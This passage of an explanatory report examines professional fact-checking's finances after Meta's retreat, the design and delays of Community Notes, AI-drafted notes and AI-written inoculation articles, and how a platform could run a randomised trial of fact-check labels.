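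Full Fact also builds AI tools that monitor the media for claims, which more than 40 organisations in 30 countries have used. During the 2024 British election campaign, its tools processed 142,909 items, including news articles and social media posts, totalling more than 136 million words. Its staff did more than 450 hours of monitoring and reached about 217 verdicts, roughly one for every 660 items. Most of those items presumably needed no checking, but the software had greatly expanded the search while people still had to reach the verdicts. AI also adds to the work, since false content made with AI now accounts for nearly a quarter of what the charity checks, according to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026).

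Until recently, Meta paid for much of the world's fact-checking. On 7 January 2025 it announced that it would end its American partnerships and rely on notes written by users, a change its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented as a return to free expression. Meta began testing the notes that March, and three weeks later they started to appear and the American programme closed, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026).

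The programme has continued in other countries, reportedly with less money for 2026. On 9 September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries, but not in Brazil, its largest market in the region. Users there can sign up to write notes, which are not yet public, and fact-checkers carry on as before. Meta intends to publish notes and phase out the fact-checkers once it is confident that the system works, but has given no date. It has announced no changes in other countries.

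Regulators, however, can push companies to fact-check. *Meta and TikTok agree to fact-check border content after Ceuta tragedy* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two companies agreed, under pressure from the European Union, to fact-check misinformation about the Spanish border at Ceuta after a surge there in July left nearly 100 people dead.

Meta's decision has hurt fact-checkers' finances. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, Meta's programme supplied 34.3% of the average organisation's revenue in 2025, down from 45.5% in 2024, while TikTok's share fell from 11.9% to 5.1%. Revenue fell at 45.3% of organisations, and 38.3% cut staff. Among those still in Meta's programme, 37.7% drew more than half of their income from it, so a further withdrawal could close some of them. Ryan counted ten new fact-checking projects in 2025 and more than thirty that stopped. The projects that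 stopped include the Irish-based Logically Facts, which had lost its revenue from Meta and TikTok.

The losses are modest so far, at about 4% of projects in the year to June 2026. But a designer who plans to use an archive of fact-checks should find out who funds it.

### Notes written by users

Community Notes, the main substitute for professional fact-checking, began on X in 2021 as Birdwatch. In *Beyond Community Notes*, Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 56 studies of X's system and compared its design with the versions at Meta, TikTok and YouTube, all based on X's published algorithm. They concluded that it remains unclear whether such systems can replace professional fact-checking.

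A user writes a short note, which on Meta's platforms must include a link to a source, and other users rate it as helpful or not. The algorithm publishes the note only if people who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. It infers disagreement entirely from past ratings and has no data on users' politics. An expert who advised Meta's Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, pointed out that if a country's contributors happen to split over a football star, the algorithm may bridge that division instead of the political one.

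The requirement for agreement blocks many poor notes but also many good ones. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* gathers evidence from X. In one study of notes proposed between January 2021 and January 2025, 8.3% were published, with an average delay of 26 hours. In another analysis, notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the original post. In a third, 74% of misleading posts with an accurate proposed note never displayed it.

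Delay matters because posts get most of their views early. If half of a post's remaining views occur every 12 hours (another illustrative figure), a note that arrives after 26 hours reaches 22% of the views, and one that arrives after 65.7 hours reaches about 2%.

By the same arithmetic, if the 54 false posts in the earlier example all got fact-checks after 26 hours, and all false posts drew equal numbers of views, about 6% of the views of false posts would include a fact-check. Martel and Rand's labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6%. If the fact-checks had the same effect, the average reduction across all views of false posts would be less than 2%. Publishing the same fact-checks faster could raise this average almost fivefold.

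Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, examined Instagram posts that the news agency AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% carried a Community Note, compared with 20.5% on X. Posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud. Meta replied that its notes label twice as many posts a day as the American fact-checking programme did, and that its system needs time to develop.

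Both sides may be right, because users choose different claims from professionals. Notes tend to address simpler problems such as doctored images, while fact-checkers take on complex or disputed claims. A count of labelled posts therefore can't show whether notes are an adequate replacement. Mantzarlis's comparison is also biased against notes, because it scores them on one agency's choice of claims without scoring the agency on the users' choice.

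When fact-checkers in Meta's programme rate a post false, altered or partly false, Meta may stop recommending it and show it to fewer people. A note has no effect on distribution, so replacing fact-checkers with notes removes this limit on a post's spread as well as the fact-checkers' finding. Fact-checkers are also among the sources that note contributors on X cite most often, so cutting their funding may weaken the notes too. The Oversight Board repeated in September 2026 that Meta shouldn't treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

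A paired system could use both. In a public comment to the Board, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network proposed a "fast lane" for certified fact-checkers, in which the platform would approve their notes automatically or give their ratings more weight. This would shorten the delay, but it would drop the requirement that people with differing views agree on a note, which is the system's main defence against accusations of bias.

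### Notes and articles written by AI

Since June 2025, X has allowed AI systems to draft notes, which users then rate as usual. Because drafting is quick, this could greatly increase the number of proposed notes. But most notes already fail for lack of ratings, and more drafts would add to the backlog unless raters agree on AI notes more easily. In a small experiment, people rated notes that an AI system had combined from several users' contributions as more helpful than the best existing note. However, a fluent note can be rated helpful and still be wrong.

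Between May and September 2025, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts interviewed 29 professional fact-checkers, whose organisations work in 41 countries, for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026). Many thought Community Notes were a good idea that worked badly in practice. Several watched the notes for early signs of which claims were spreading. The interviewees saw AI as useful for drafting, summarising and finding earlier fact-checks, but many didn't want it to publish notes without human supervision. One worried that AI systems built in one part of the world misread questions from elsewhere.

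The researchers turned these views into a workflow. AI sorts the posts that users report, ordinary contributors add context to simple or already checked claims, and professionals investigate complex and high-stakes ones. Contributors can pass a claim to the professionals. For the nitrate sentence, a contributor could link to an existing fact-check. If there were no fact-check, somebody would have to read the laboratory records.

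Fact-checkers have an interest in keeping their role. Their opinions about AI notes also can't rest on much experience, because X introduced AI note writers only after the interviews had begun. Nobody has compared the proposed workflow with a simpler one. Still, it would save professional fact-checkers' time, the scarcest resource in the worked example, by reserving them for claims that others can't settle.

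Some users already ask a chatbot instead of waiting for a human fact-check. Glauser reports that submissions of Community Notes fell substantially when X launched a Grok account that answers questions in public in March 2025. Other things may have changed at the same time, so Grok may not have caused the fall. If it did, people are replacing a slow human process with one that accepted at least a fifth of the posts that the notes had called misleading. A chatbot's miss also does more damage than a detector's, because the chatbot tells the person who asked that a false post is true, while the detector only leaves the post unmarked.

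AI can also write corrections before a rumour spreads. *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and the California Institute of Technology. Before the 2024 American election, they randomly assigned 4,293 registered voters to one of five false rumours, on subjects such as voting machines and voter rolls. Some read a short AI-written article that warned them about the rumour and gave accurate information, while others read an article about remote work. Everyone then read an article promoting the rumour, adapted from one on the right-wing site Breitbart.

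Confidence in the rumour rose by an average of 0.43 points on a 10-point scale among people who had read the neutral article and fell slightly among those who had read the AI-written warning. A week later the benefit was smaller but remained. WashU's *Betsy Sinclair Publishes New Article on AI and Misinformation* reports that the warnings also modestly offset a decline in confidence in how the country runs its elections.

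The most important finding for running a system is that the AI's articles worked as well without further human editing as with it, once experts had refined its instructions. Reviewers can therefore check one set of instructions instead of every article. In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, an earlier version of the study, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) compared the approach to mRNA vaccine technology, in which a standard method can produce new vaccines quickly.

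This speeds up writing but not fact-checking. The team's public demonstration drafts its articles from trusted, already established facts. Officials and journalists had examined rumours about voting machines for years, but nobody may have looked into a new rumour about one town's water. Every rumour in the experiment was false, so the results can't show whether the warnings would have made people doubt a true report of an election problem. Participants also read the articles because the researchers asked them to, so the experiment didn't test whether people would choose to read them.

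### Evidence from real feeds

Laboratory and survey experiments can measure belief accurately, but their participants look at every headline and label. Evidence from live platforms is nearly always about what people share or click.

Glauser also describes two of the largest field trials, in which Hause Lin and colleagues ran advertisements encouraging people to consider accuracy before sharing. On Facebook, with 33 million users, the ads reduced the sharing of misinformation by 2.6% among people who had shared some before. On Twitter, with more than 157,000 users, they reduced it by up to 6.3% among previous sharers who saw at least one ad. The Facebook trial followed people for only an hour after the ad, and the Twitter trial for days to weeks.

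Martel and Rand's labels, by comparison, reduced willingness to share false headlines by 24.6% in surveys. This difference doesn't show that effects shrink to a tenth outside the laboratory, because the two interventions differ. A label identifies a particular falsehood when someone sees it, while an ad is a general reminder that people may scroll past. Intentions also overstate action, as the French experiment showed.

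Field studies of Community Notes disagree, probably in large part because of delay. According to the Oversight Board, some found that engagement with a misleading post fell, sometimes substantially, after a note appeared. A study of the system's launch on X, cited by Bozkurt and colleagues, found no significant reduction in overall engagement with misleading posts. A note can reduce engagement among the people who see it and still make little difference to the total if most people saw the post before the note appeared.

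Another difficulty with the before-and-after studies is that engagement with almost any post falls as it ages. Researchers have to estimate how far it would have fallen without the note, usually from similar posts that got none. Users choose which posts to annotate, so the two sets of posts may differ in ways the researchers can't see. Counts of reposts and likes also don't measure what readers believed.

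### A fair test on a platform

A platform can avoid these problems by choosing at random who sees what. When Meta starts to publish notes in its Latin American test, it could randomly assign users to see fact-checkers' labels, notes, both or neither, and keep its usual rules for removing dangerous falsehoods in all four groups. The testing that Meta described to the Board covers how the rating algorithm behaves locally, which languages it handles and who takes part, so it would not show whether notes or labels help readers.

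Labels and demotion need separate tests. If Meta shows a post to fewer people after fact-checkers rate it false, sharing will fall even if nobody reads the label. The company could demote a post equally in every group during the trial, or randomise demotion separately.

Randomising individual users can make labels look less effective than they are. If people who see labels share fewer false posts, their friends in the group without labels will see fewer of them too. The platform can reduce this problem by assigning whole clusters of closely connected users to the same group.

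The platform also needs a measure of falsehood that doesn't depend on its own marks. If it counts only posts marked by fact-checkers or notes, it will miss unmarked false posts, including any that gained credibility from the implied truth effect. Independent fact-checkers could rate a random sample of posts, weighted towards popular ones, without knowing which groups had seen them. The sample would also include the true posts needed to detect general scepticism.

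The main outcomes would be how often users share true and false posts and how much they believe each. The sharing results need to include total activity, because a fall in shared misinformation might just mean that people were using the platform less. Glauser describes a preprint on celebrity videos against ethnic hatred in Nigeria, in which people who saw the videos were less likely to share hateful content but also spent less time on Twitter. For belief, the platform could ask a random sample of users in each group about a few claims from their own feeds a day or two later, and ask others after a month.

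Only a platform has enough users for the sharing test. If 1% of users share a false post in a given week, detecting a 5% reduction, to 0.95%, takes about 610,000 people per group at the usual 80% power and 5% significance level. Detecting a 2.6% reduction, the effect of the Facebook ads, takes about 2.3 million. Assigning clusters instead of individuals raises both figures. A university team with a few thousand users of a browser extension should concentrate on measuring belief, and could randomly hide the fact-check for some claims and some users.

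Outside researchers should agree on the analysis before the trial begins and have access to the data afterwards, because a platform that has already announced a replacement for its fact-checkers has a stake in the result. Meta told the Board that it plans to publish its notes and ratings for download, but those data would not show who saw a note or what they believed. Full Fact wants the British government to use a data law to give independent researchers, including accredited fact-checkers, secure access to platforms' data.
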